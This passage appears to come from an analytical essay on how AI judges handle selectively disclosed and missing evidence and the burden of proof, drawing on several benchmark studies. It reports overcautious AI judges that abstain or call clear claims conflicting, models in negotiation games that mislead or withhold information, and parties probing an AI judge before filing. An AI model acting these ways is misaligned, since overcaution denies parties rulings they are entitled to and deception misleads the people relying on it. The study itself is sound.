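Suppose instead that each advocate has 100 observations from this population, and that the adjudicator gives each observation one slot before anybody knows its value. If an advocate withholds an observation, its slot stays empty. The first advocate shows only the 9s, about 20 of them, and the second shows only the 4s, about 80 of them, so the mean of the record is about 5.

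The same answer comes from a balance equation. The reader averages whatever is on display, so an item above the current average raises it and an item below lowers it. If the average is c, the first advocate shows everything above c and the second shows everything below. At an average, the upward and downward deviations must cancel:

½ × 1/5 × (9 − c) = ½ × 4/5 × (c − 4).

On each side, the ½ is the advocate's share of the slots, the fraction is the proportion of those slots the advocate fills, and the bracket is each item's distance from c. Multiplying both sides by 10 gives 9 − c = 4(c − 4), so c = 5. In any population, not just one of 9s and 4s, the deviations above the mean balance those below it, so in large pools equal exposure leads back to the true mean even if the distribution is lopsided.

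The result depends on empty slots staying empty. If the first advocate can move the weight of its 80 unused slots to its twenty 9s, each 9 counts five times as much. The second advocate does the same with its 4s. The fractions 1/5 and 4/5 then disappear from the equation, leaving

½ × (9 − c) = ½ × (c − 4),

and c = 6.5 however rare the 9s are.

| Share of 9s in the population | True mean | Reader's estimate if unused weight expires | Reader's estimate if each side can move it |
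|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3/5 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |

If advocates can move weight from the items they withhold to the items they present, the estimate no longer responds to the truth at all. When observations can take many values, each side puts all its weight on its most extreme item, and the outcome depends only on the range of possible values and how exposure is divided. Cao and Sun find that letting advocates move even a small part of their unused weight makes them hold back some mildly favourable items. Ordinary page limits allow this, since a party that leaves out a bad report can use the page for a good one.

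All of this assumes that the reader averages what it sees and infers nothing from the empty slots. Cao and Sun base this assumption on experiments in which people were not sceptical enough, but acknowledge that the experiments do not show people ignoring selection completely. A language model that reads a bundle of documents may not average them either. But its operator could make the assumption true by having the model extract a number from each document and having ordinary software calculate the mean.

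The scheme also works only if both sides have their own evidence. If the contractor alone holds the inspection reports, it fills its slots with passes, and the other side has no failures to submit. Equal exposure is right only if both sides draw from the same population. If one side's evidence tends to lie further from the truth in its favour, that side should get less than half. The estimate is also less precise than one from a complete record. When observations are spread evenly over a range, its variance in large pools is 25% higher.

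An adjudicator that allows for selection can also adjust how many items a party shows and how many it chooses from. According to Cao and Sun, the design analysis in Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Strategic Sample Selection* varies both. In the inspection case, the probability of a defect is 45% after the contractor shows three passes picked from ten reports, but it would be 18% if the contractor had only four reports to pick from.

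### What parties can do with a published rule

A published rule lets parties tailor their evidence to it, but Glazer and Rubinstein account for this by choosing their rules on the assumption that the speaker will do whatever works best against them. Demanding a 5 makes five mistakes even if every contractor has read the rule. The seven-pass rule works better when contractors know it, because otherwise a contractor with eight passes might think three were enough, submit only three, and lose. Keeping the rule secret also favours parties that can learn it in other ways, for instance by testing an AI judge before filing. A large construction company with hundreds of disputes would probably work out the seven-pass rule long before a homeowner with one.

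Publishing the decision rule is riskier when parties can still create evidence. A contractor that knows it needs seven passes can keep ordering inspections until it has them. If it orders twenty, it will get at least seven passes 75% of the time even if the work is defective. The adjudicator therefore has to fix the list of inspections as well as the number of passes. Likewise, in Cao and Sun's scheme, the organiser registers every study before the results are known, each slot accepts only its own study's authenticated result, and nobody can split a result into several entries or substitute another.

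Some rules also depend on a random choice that the party must not be able to predict. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with three facts, each equally likely to be good or bad, where the speaker deserves a yes if at least two are good. The listener can check only one. The best rule without randomness is wrong 25% of the time. If the speaker has to name two good facts and the listener checks one of them at random, the error rate falls to about 19%, because a speaker with only one good fact gets caught half the time. If the speaker can predict which one the listener will check, a speaker with only one good fact can make sure that fact is the one checked, and the error rate rises to 38%. An AI adjudicator's operator can publish such a rule in full, but should make the random draw only after the party has committed to its claim.

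## Can AI judges tell that something is missing?

The seven-pass rule works only because the adjudicator knows there were ten inspections. If nobody mentions the number, an AI judge has to work out from the file that three reports are too few. It then has to decide who could have supplied the others and how far their absence should change its estimate. Researchers have tested whether language models notice gaps, and the models did fairly poorly. Researchers have studied the other two abilities much less.

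### Deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify the missing lines when given a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could do the task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, which combines the share of missing lines it found with the share of its answers that were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6%, and no model scored above 40% on the code.

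The models found additions much more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines at the same rate, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues think the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on particular parts of its input. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves the model nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by 41.9% on average. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marked gap would be easier for any reader to find.

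Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores by only 7.9%, and the added reasoning was longer than the two versions combined. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. If case files are similar, a party that removes one damaging report will be harder to catch than one that removes half the folder.

These models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The task was also easier than an adjudicator's in one important way, because the models were given the complete original.

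### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) set a more realistic task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors use AI "scribes" to turn a consultation into a written note, and a second model may then check the note against the transcript for errors. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs, they created an omission by deleting the main statement of a fact. In the other 202, they added or altered something. The researchers chose what to delete, so no interested party was trying to hide anything.

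They tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model. The designs covered every combination of three choices:

- whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also that the note was complete;
- whether it answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10;
- whether it answered once, or eight times with the answers combined.

The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

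In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the obvious remedies failed. Asking the judge to check completeness made it flag more notes, both clean ones and those with omissions, and asking for a score instead of a yes or no made it flag fewer of both. Asking eight times helped slightly. An automated search for better prompts produced no improvement that held up on new consultations. In a judge already in commercial use, an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without raising false alarms. But that judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes, and Fox and colleagues considered anything above 10% unusable.

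A Gemini-family model had the same weakness, scoring at least 0.95 on added or altered facts and at most 0.68 on omissions. However, one of its designs caught about 20% of omissions while flagging fewer than 4% of clean notes, so exact detection rates depend on the model. People may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

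### Listing what should be there

A judge that is asked whether the note records the patient's allergy to clindamycin can search for it, but the question "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to look for. The remedy that partly worked replaces the open question with a checklist. The model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then looks for each one in the note.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first is a pipeline in which one step extracts the facts without access to the note, another removes weak entries and grades how serious each remaining fact is, and a third checks whether each fact appears in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second version puts the whole procedure into a single prompt, which the automated search had produced. This version worked only after they let the model reason, which the search had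 not allowed.

The last two columns below apply Bayes' theorem to their figures, on the assumption that half of all notes have an omission.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | Probability of an omission after a flag | Probability of an omission after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Best yes-or-no design | 42.3% | 32.1% | 57% | 46% |
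| Checklist pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 90% | 44% |
| Checklist in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 86% | 40% |

A flag from either checklist method is strong evidence of a gap, but no flag is weak evidence that the note is complete. The single prompt still missed 63% of the notes with omissions. An adjudicator that caught concealment 36.9% of the time would have to fine a contractor more than $51,000 to deter it from hiding reports in a $30,000 dispute.

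The pipeline costs about ten times as much per note as the single prompt ($0.45 versus less than $0.05). But the single prompt returns only a low score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact, so an arbitrator could ask the contractor about it.

Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for about a third of the improvement in paired discrimination. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact, with a similar list, raised it to 0.786. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. With false alarms held at 2.1%, an average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts. An AI adjudicator should therefore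 avoid reducing a case file to a completeness score, because one missing inspection report would barely affect the score of a file with a thousand delivery notes.

When the note repeated the deleted fact elsewhere, the pipeline caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. An AI judge might similarly overlook a missing inspection report if the contractor's cover letter mentions the inspection.

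The settings did not carry over to real notes either. In a set of 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 22.4% of those where earlier reviewers had found nothing wrong, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the reviewers could have missed things. After Fox and colleagues reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms. Anyone using a checklist in arbitration would also have to calibrate it on real case files.

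A bigger obstacle in a dispute is that nobody gives the adjudicator a transcript of everything that happened. It has to use other sources to work out which records to expect, such as a contract that requires ten inspections or an invoice for the inspector's visit. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, similarly looks for events that should have led to a later record, such as an incident that should have produced a written review. An agent that says no review exists gets full credit only if it looked in the places where one should be. But if a contractor withholds both the invoice and the inspection report, the adjudicator may have no way to infer that the inspection took place.

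### Registers with missing entries

An incomplete checklist can also mislead the judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied this with internet technical standards, some of which replace older ones. The judge had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force. It saw the titles, dates and summaries of the older and newer standards, but no sentence saying that one replaced the other. In some versions, it also saw a line from a register of replacements.

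Shah and colleagues deleted half of the register's 48 entries at random, which made 24 replaced standards wrongly appear to be still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

| What the judge saw besides the two summaries | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Register line: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
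| Register line: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| "In force", labelled as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning that the register is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete register than with the summaries alone. Although the line "no replacement recorded" was true, the models caught far fewer errors when they had the register, and they didn't comment on most of the ones they missed.

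Warning the judges that the register was incomplete largely solved this problem for the three stronger models, but it also brought back false alarms. Some older standards had been updated but not replaced, and the register correctly showed them as in force. With the register but no warning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini never flagged these standards. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 and Gemini flagged 6, the same numbers as when they had no register. The judges seem to have ignored the register when they should have given it less weight.

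A simple instruction such as "the parties may have left things out" might therefore make an AI judge distrust the whole file, including the parts that are complete.

In a further run, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the register conflicted with the other evidence. Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 errors, and no other model did so for more than three. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts earlier but had no way to report them. An AI arbitrator's output form should probably include a space for missing or conflicting records, though most of these models would usually have left it blank.

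### What a gap justifies

Even a judge that notices a gap can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose somebody asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and no title on a list contains it. The answer is no if the list is the official index of every paper, but unknown if it is the top 20 results of a search.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built 2,500 pairs of questions like this, in which only the description of the list's coverage changed. They tested three fairly small models. Without instructions on how to treat coverage, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" from an inadequate list 37% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 41% and Gemma-4-12B 76%. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these figures to 28%, 12% and 25%.

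The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was partial. Across the four main ways of prompting them, they got at most 28% of those cases right. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13%, but raised the share of justified "no" answers it declined to give from 13% to 31%.

A contractor's folder is much more like a page of search results than an official index. A judge that sees three passed inspections in the folder and concludes that none failed is making the same mistake as these models. Larger models may do better. The test also allowed only two answers, so it can't show whether a model would move its estimate from 50% to 54% or to 75%.

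Developers sometimes use a blanket rule to prevent unjustified conclusions. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), for example, never allows a claim to be marked "refuted" merely because the evidence doesn't mention it. This is sensible when checking an encyclopedia against a few web pages, but an AI judge following the same rule could not have ruled against the goldsmith in *Armory* for failing to produce the jewel. The opposite error also occurs. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 ruled "ineligible" in 68% of cases that lacked critical facts, although nothing in them was disqualifying.

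Older models' stated confidence also seems to have depended little on how much evidence was missing. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, removed about half the sentences from the worked explanations accompanying a set of maths problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97% to 77%, but its average stated confidence fell only from 99% to 96%.

Models do better with evidence they can see. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play the court in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Evidence arrived in an order that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. Large models' estimates of guilt correlated moderately with those predicted by Bayes' theorem. But the court eventually saw all the evidence in every case, so the models never had to draw inferences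 from missing evidence.

### Models in hidden-information games

No published study seems to have directly tested whether an AI judge can tell who could have supplied a missing document, or whether it infers the right amount from a party's silence. The closest evidence comes from games in which some players know things that others don't.

*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) tests whether models can tell who has information. It uses The Chameleon, a game in which every player except one knows a secret word. Each player says a single related word, and they then vote on who doesn't know the secret. When all the players were GPT-5, the informed players identified the uninformed one in 64% of games. In one version, the informed players still lost every four-player game because their clues gave the secret away. Working out who is bluffing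 from a one-word clue is related to working out who has a maintenance log, but an adjudicator would mostly rely on documents.

In bargaining, models tend to be too trusting. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports negotiations in which one side had information the other lacked. The informed side rarely lied outright but often misled the other side or withheld information. A language model graded the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral, and the scores were generally 2 or higher. The uninformed side also got worse prices. When neither side knew the other's price, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were somewhat more sceptical, scoring between 1.44 and 1.81.

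Newer models can also be too suspicious. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one player knows which room is deadly and can warn the others. When the warnings were honest, 84% of uninformed Claude Opus 5 players and 65% of uninformed GPT-5.6 Sol players still expressed doubt about them. Across all models, 44% of doubters entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of the others, though the doubt may not have caused all of that difference.

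A model's scepticism in one game is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a silent contractor. The players in these games mostly make claims that nobody can verify, whereas a contractor withholds a document that would be convincing if it appeared. The games also have no burden of proof, and no player has to rule on a dispute between two other parties.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), another negotiation study, suggests that an AI party's silence may sometimes mean very little. One type of buyer had more to lose if the supplier learned its type. Those buyers revealed their type truthfully 48.2% of the time and posed as the other type 4.0% of the time, so they withheld it the other 47.8% of the time. The other buyers withheld theirs 46.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of withholding is therefore about 1.03, and a supplier who started at even odds should put the chance that a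 withholding buyer is the type with more to lose at only about 51%. These rates are rough because a language model classified the messages and no human checked its labels.

### An experiment with a missing log

A researcher could use the maintenance log example to test what these games leave out. As before, the log favours the contractor with probability 0.8 if the work is sound and 0.4 if it is defective, and the prior odds of a defect are even. The researcher would give an AI judge many case files without a log, varying who could have had one and how likely that was. The researcher would also assume that whoever has the log submits it whenever it helps their side.

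| Who might have the log | Probability that they have it | Correct probability of a defect when nobody submits it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 1 | 75% |
| Contractor | 0.9 | 70% |
| Contractor | 0.3 | 54% |
| Nobody | 0 | 50% |
| Customer | 0.3 | 47% |
| Customer | 0.9 | 36% |

The customer's rows use the same arithmetic in reverse. A customer who has the log would submit it if it were unfavourable to the contractor. The probability that the log is unfavourable is 0.6 if the work is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. If there is a 0.9 chance that the customer has the log, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.46/0.82, or 0.56, which favours the contractor. A judge that treats every missing document as the contractor's fault would get these rows wrong.

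The researcher could measure the size of the judge's inferences by fitting

judge's log odds of a defect = a + b × correct log odds of a defect.

A judge that draws inferences of the right size has a = 0 and b = 1. If b is between 0 and 1, the judge's estimates change too little depending on who has the log. A judge that ignores silence gives a probability of 50% every time, so it has a = 0 and b = 0. One that always gives 75% also has b = 0, but its a is about 1.1.

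To find out which ability fails, the researcher would run each case with different amounts of help. In the hardest version, the judge gets only the file, where a contract clause or an invoice implies that a log should exist. In easier versions, the researcher also tells it that the log is missing, then who probably has it, and finally all the probabilities. If a judge does well only when told that the log is missing, it can reason about gaps but doesn't notice them. If it fails even with all the probabilities, better checklists won't help, and its designers should use ordinary software to calculate the inference. Some files should contain the log, so that a judge can't do well by reporting a missing log every time.

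In a further version, a second model would play the contractor, with a reward for winning, and decide whether to submit the log. The correct answers would then depend on how often that model withholds favourable and unfavourable logs, which the researcher can count. Human volunteers should judge the same files for comparison. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) notes, citing earlier experiments, that buyers often fail to see that withheld information indicates poor quality, so an AI judge could make the same mistake and still do no worse than the people it replaces.

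## Do AI judges hold back when the evidence does not settle the matter?

An AI judge could notice the missing maintenance log, correctly put the probability of a defect at 54%, and still give the wrong ruling. If the standard of proof is 75%, it should hold that the customer has not proved the defect, but it might rule for the customer anyway. With stronger evidence, it might make the opposite mistake and call a proven claim unproven. Researchers have found AI judges making both mistakes, mostly in fact-checking, where a judge may return a non-directional verdict, one that favours neither side.

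Most of these tests use AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations investigated. Each claim comes with questions, answers drawn from web sources, and one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The last label also covers claims that cherry-pick true facts. Fact-checkers gathered this evidence, so no interested party chose what the AI judges saw.

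### One-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave AI judges 285 of these claims, 150 labelled "conflicting" and 35 labelled "not enough evidence". The judges received the fact-checkers' own evidence, so they could not have missed one side through a poor search. The instructions also pushed them towards "conflicting", with a list of four situations that called for that verdict, a warning not to label such cases "refuted", and three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting".

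A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, deciding by majority, still returned "supported" or "refuted" on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%). One was the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. In nearly half of the 28 verdicts, two judges outvoted a third that had not taken a side.

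Xu then tested four newer models individually.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts on "conflicting" claims | One-sided verdicts on "not enough evidence" claims | Correct verdicts on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

Mistral Small 4 has the lowest figure in the first column partly because it classified so much evidence as conflicting, including the evidence for 18% of the claims where it pointed one way. The middle column covers only 35 claims, so small differences there mean little.

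The instructions mattered a lot. When Xu reduced them to the four labels and a short explanation of each, all four models gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. An operator who only offers an AI judge the option of not taking sides should expect it to take a side in most such cases.

### Recognising the conflict and ruling anyway

To test whether the judges had overlooked the conflict or had seen it and ruled anyway, Xu showed each judge the same claim and evidence again, without asking for a verdict. The judge had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in the evidence for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims that it had decided one-sidedly, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On claims where their one-sided verdicts had been correct, they reported a conflict only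 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed checks that Xu had set beforehand for this method, so the question remains open for them.

The new question drew the judges' attention to the conflict, so their answers don't prove that they had considered it when they ruled. Another of Xu's experiments comes closer, because the judges first listed the evidence on each side and then ruled with their own list in front of them. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and in 18 of them it had listed evidence pointing the other way. Claude Sonnet 5 had done the same in 23 of its 33. A checklist can help a judge notice what is missing from a file, but in most of these cases the judge had already noticed the opposing evidence.

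Listing the evidence first reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, which meant 17 fewer mistakes. However, the share of one-sided claims that it wrongly called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%, which added 11 mistakes. Only gpt-oss-120b improved without becoming more likely to call one-sided claims conflicting. Its rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims fell from 48.3% to 38.9%.

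Xu also tried several filters on the original panel's verdicts.

| Filter | One-sided verdicts on "conflicting" claims | Correct verdicts on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any of the three judges says so | 10.0% | 67% |
| Average confidence of at least 90% | 10.7% | 65% |
| A separate model checks for mixed evidence | 10.0% | 65% |
| Separate check and confidence of at least 90% | 6.0% | 56% |

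Every filter let through some one-sided verdicts and removed many correct ones. Confidence was a poor guide because the panel was almost as confident when it should have held back (90% on average) as when it was right to rule (93%).

### How far to trust the labels

All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and Xu acknowledges that the "conflicting" label may be unreliable. Two reviewers applied the same written guidelines to 20 claims and agreed on only 10. One reviewer would have kept the "conflicting" verdict for three claims, and the other for two different ones. In a separate reading, 9 of the 20 claims were too vague to be true or false, often because they used a word such as "unfair" or gave no date. Xu never completed the full review and reports no rate that people have confirmed.

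The results are also difficult to apply to adjudication because courts rule against some of the evidence in almost every contested case. A fact-checker might reasonably label six passes and four failures "conflicting", but the customer should still win an ordinary civil claim on that record. Xu's results are good evidence that AI judges disregard an instruction to report a conflict, but much weaker evidence that they pick the wrong side.

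### Verdicts with the relevant evidence removed

The right response is clearer when a judge has no relevant evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* with 300 AVeriTeC claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with conflicting evidence and 45 with too little evidence. For each claim, they prepared a packet of usually eight passages that mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages written for other claims. A second packet contained only the passages written for other claims.

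They compared a single judge, a majority vote over five readings by the same model, and a procedure they call a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, two models offer quotations that support or refute the claim. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without knowing which side it was meant to help. Ordinary software checks that the quotations are genuine and works out the verdict, or abstains if the auditor's findings don't support one.

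In the table, a procedure "decides" a claim if it returns anything other than "not enough information". The 9B and 27B models are versions of Qwen 3.5 with about 9 and 27 billion parameters.

| Procedure | Correct, with the evidence | Decided, with the evidence | Decided, without the evidence | Of these, matching the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 43 | 27 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 21 | 17 |
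| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 38 | 28 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 153 | 149 | 25 | 19 |

The vote of five did best with the evidence, at 196 correct, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not run it without the evidence.

Even without relevant evidence, the four procedures decided between 7% and 14% of the claims. Between 63% and 81% of those verdicts matched the label, whereas guessing between "supported" and "refuted" would match about 35%. The models may have remembered the news stories or the fact-checks. Some of the passages may also have happened to help, because the researchers had chosen passages on similar topics.

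A model does little harm by answering from memory when the claim is about a public event. In a private dispute, such as one over a contractor's wiring, it has no memory of the work, only general impressions of contractors. Even if those impressions are accurate, a ruling based on them uses information that neither party submitted or had a chance to answer.

At least one of these verdicts was based on a passage in the packet rather than on memory. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the packet without evidence included a passage about a prank website called React 365. Both of the Tribunal's proposing models quoted it as a refutation, the 9B auditor accepted the quotation, and the software issued a verdict of "refuted". The quotation was genuine but irrelevant to the claim, and the 27B auditor rejected it.

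### The larger model that decided less

Without the evidence, the 27B judge decided only half as many claims as the 9B judge, but it was also much more reluctant to decide when it had the evidence. It then answered "not enough information" 151 times, against 93 for the 9B judge, and got 30 fewer claims right. When it did decide, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the 9B judge.

One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had been sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence described the incident and the eight-month sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge called the missing names a minor gap and answered "supported", which matched the label. The 27B judge answered "not enough information". The two models interpreted the passage the same way but applied different standards of proof.

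The totals suggest that this was the general pattern. Adding the evidence raised the 9B judge's odds of deciding a claim from 43/257 to 203/97, a factor of 12.5, and the 27B judge's odds from 21/279 to 146/154, a factor of 12.6. By this measure, the judges were equally good at telling a useful packet from a useless one, but each in effect applied its own standard of proof, and the larger model's was higher.

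Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording the standard for sufficient evidence alongside the labels. They caution against concluding that larger models are generally more reluctant, because they developed the judge's instructions on the 9B model and ran compressed versions of all the models with reasoning switched off. They also cite earlier question-answering work in which the larger models were the ones that answered too readily.

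The Tribunal abstained for a different reason. It did so on nearly half of the claims, including 63 that the 9B judge got right on its own. According to one claim, tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the evidence included three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three of the single judges answered "refuted", while every version of the Tribunal abstained, in at least one case because a software rule blocked any numerical comparison over a period that the claim didn't mention.

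### Criminal charges without the proof

In a criminal case, doubt has to favour the accused, so a court that lacks proof must acquit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built a test on this principle from Chinese criminal cases. The larger part of it uses 200 cases, each in four versions:

- the full facts;
- a shorter account that still establishes the charge;
- an account that leaves out at least one essential fact;
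- a single sentence saying that the defendant is accused of the crime.

A language model made the cuts and people with legal training checked them, so no prosecutor or defendant chose what to disclose. The judge had to decide whether the facts established the charge. The correct answer was yes for the first two versions and no for the others, with 400 files for each answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small model.

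| Version of the judge | Unsupported charges accepted, of 400 | Supported charges rejected, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 252 | 13 |
| Model trained on pairs of similar cases | 386 | 6 |
| An AI defence lawyer challenges each step | 82 | 131 |
| Debate among several AI agents | 177 | 80 |
| PROSE, which edits the model's weights | 198 | 55 |

The trained model did very badly. Only 200 of the unsupported files contained any facts, so it must have accepted at least 186 of the 200 bare accusations. Yet it had scored almost perfectly on new cases of the kind it was trained on. Each pair of those cases had one in which the facts established the charge and one with a change that defeated it, such as the defendant having acted in self-defence. The model may have learned to convict unless it saw a reason not to, which would reverse the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues suspect it learned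 some such shortcut.

The remedies led models to accept fewer unsupported charges but reject more supported ones. PROSE was designed to avoid that trade. It rejected fewer supported charges than the defence lawyer method but accepted more than twice as many unsupported ones. A criminal court that considers a wrongful conviction much worse than a wrongful acquittal should prefer the defence lawyer method's errors to PROSE's. In an extreme case, one earlier method, used with a different small model, GLM-4-9B, accepted none of the unsupported charges but rejected 399 of the 400 supported ones.

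The test by Wang and colleagues measures whether the text contains the facts that the charge requires, not how convincing the evidence for those facts is. They say that it does not measure a judicial standard of proof.

### A moderator that would not take sides

Hearing both sides argue can also make a judge more reluctant to decide. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, a system in which one model argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a third moderates and gives the verdict. Both debaters have the same evidence. The moderator was Llama-3.1-8B, another small model.

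Before special training, the moderator wrongly answered "conflicting evidence" on 26.2% of claims that had another label, and "not enough evidence" on 9.4%. The same model working alone had error rates of 12.6% and 4.5%. He and colleagues suggest that the moderator was avoiding disagreement with either debater. Training on about 3,000 debates over claims with known answers cut the moderator's error rates to 1.5% and 2.0%, and its overall accuracy rose from 53.4% to 72.0%.

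The training also seems to have worsened the opposite error, giving a verdict without enough evidence. He and colleagues ran the system with no evidence, and the trained moderator still matched the label on 65.0% of the 500 test claims. Only 73 claims had a non-directional label, so even if it got all of those right, it must have correctly answered "supported" or "refuted" on at least 252 claims without seeing any evidence. For the untrained moderator, the same calculation gives at least 157. About 61% of the test claims were false, so scoring by accuracy would reward a moderator that had learned to answer "refuted" when in doubt, even though an adjudicator especially needs to avoid that habit.

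### From "not enough evidence" to a lost case

In adjudication, a finding of "not enough evidence" means that the party with the burden of proof loses. A fact-checker who reaches the same finding can stop there. Readers can keep their existing beliefs, and the fact-checker can revise the verdict if new evidence turns up later.

The burden of proof changes which mistakes matter. Suppose each AVeriTeC claim were a lawsuit and whoever made the claim had to prove it. "Refuted" and "not enough evidence" would then both mean that the claimant loses. A judge that confused the two would score lower as a fact-checker but would still rule for the right party. Calling a proven claim unproven would be far more serious. Of the 105 supported claims in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, claimants would have won 72 before the 9B judge and only 44 before the 27B judge. An overcautious AI judge therefore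 consistently favours the side without the burden of proof.

The label "conflicting evidence" does not correspond to a fixed outcome in a lawsuit, because the same mixed record can meet one standard of proof but not another. The judge still has to weigh the conflicting reports and compare the result with the standard, since the label records only that the reports conflict.

An AI judge also needs to know which party bears the burden of proof. Linna and Linna point out that the rules on this can be complex and are often unwritten, so an operator can't assume a model will find them in the statutes. No judge in the experiments above was told which party had the burden and how strong the proof had to be.

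### A test of burden and standard

A direct test would keep the evidence fixed and change only the burden and standard of proof. The ten inspections suit this test because the correct probability can be calculated from the number of passes, so the labels aren't open to dispute. The table shows who should win when the adjudicator has the complete record and the prior odds of a defect are even.

| Complete record | Probability of a defect | Customer must show that a defect is more likely than not | Customer must prove a defect to 75% | Contractor must prove sound work to 75% |
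|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of ten passed | 88% | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Six of ten passed | 56% | Customer | Contractor | Customer |
| Seven of ten passed | 17% | Contractor | Contractor | Contractor |
| Nobody inspected the work | 50% | Contractor | Contractor | Customer |

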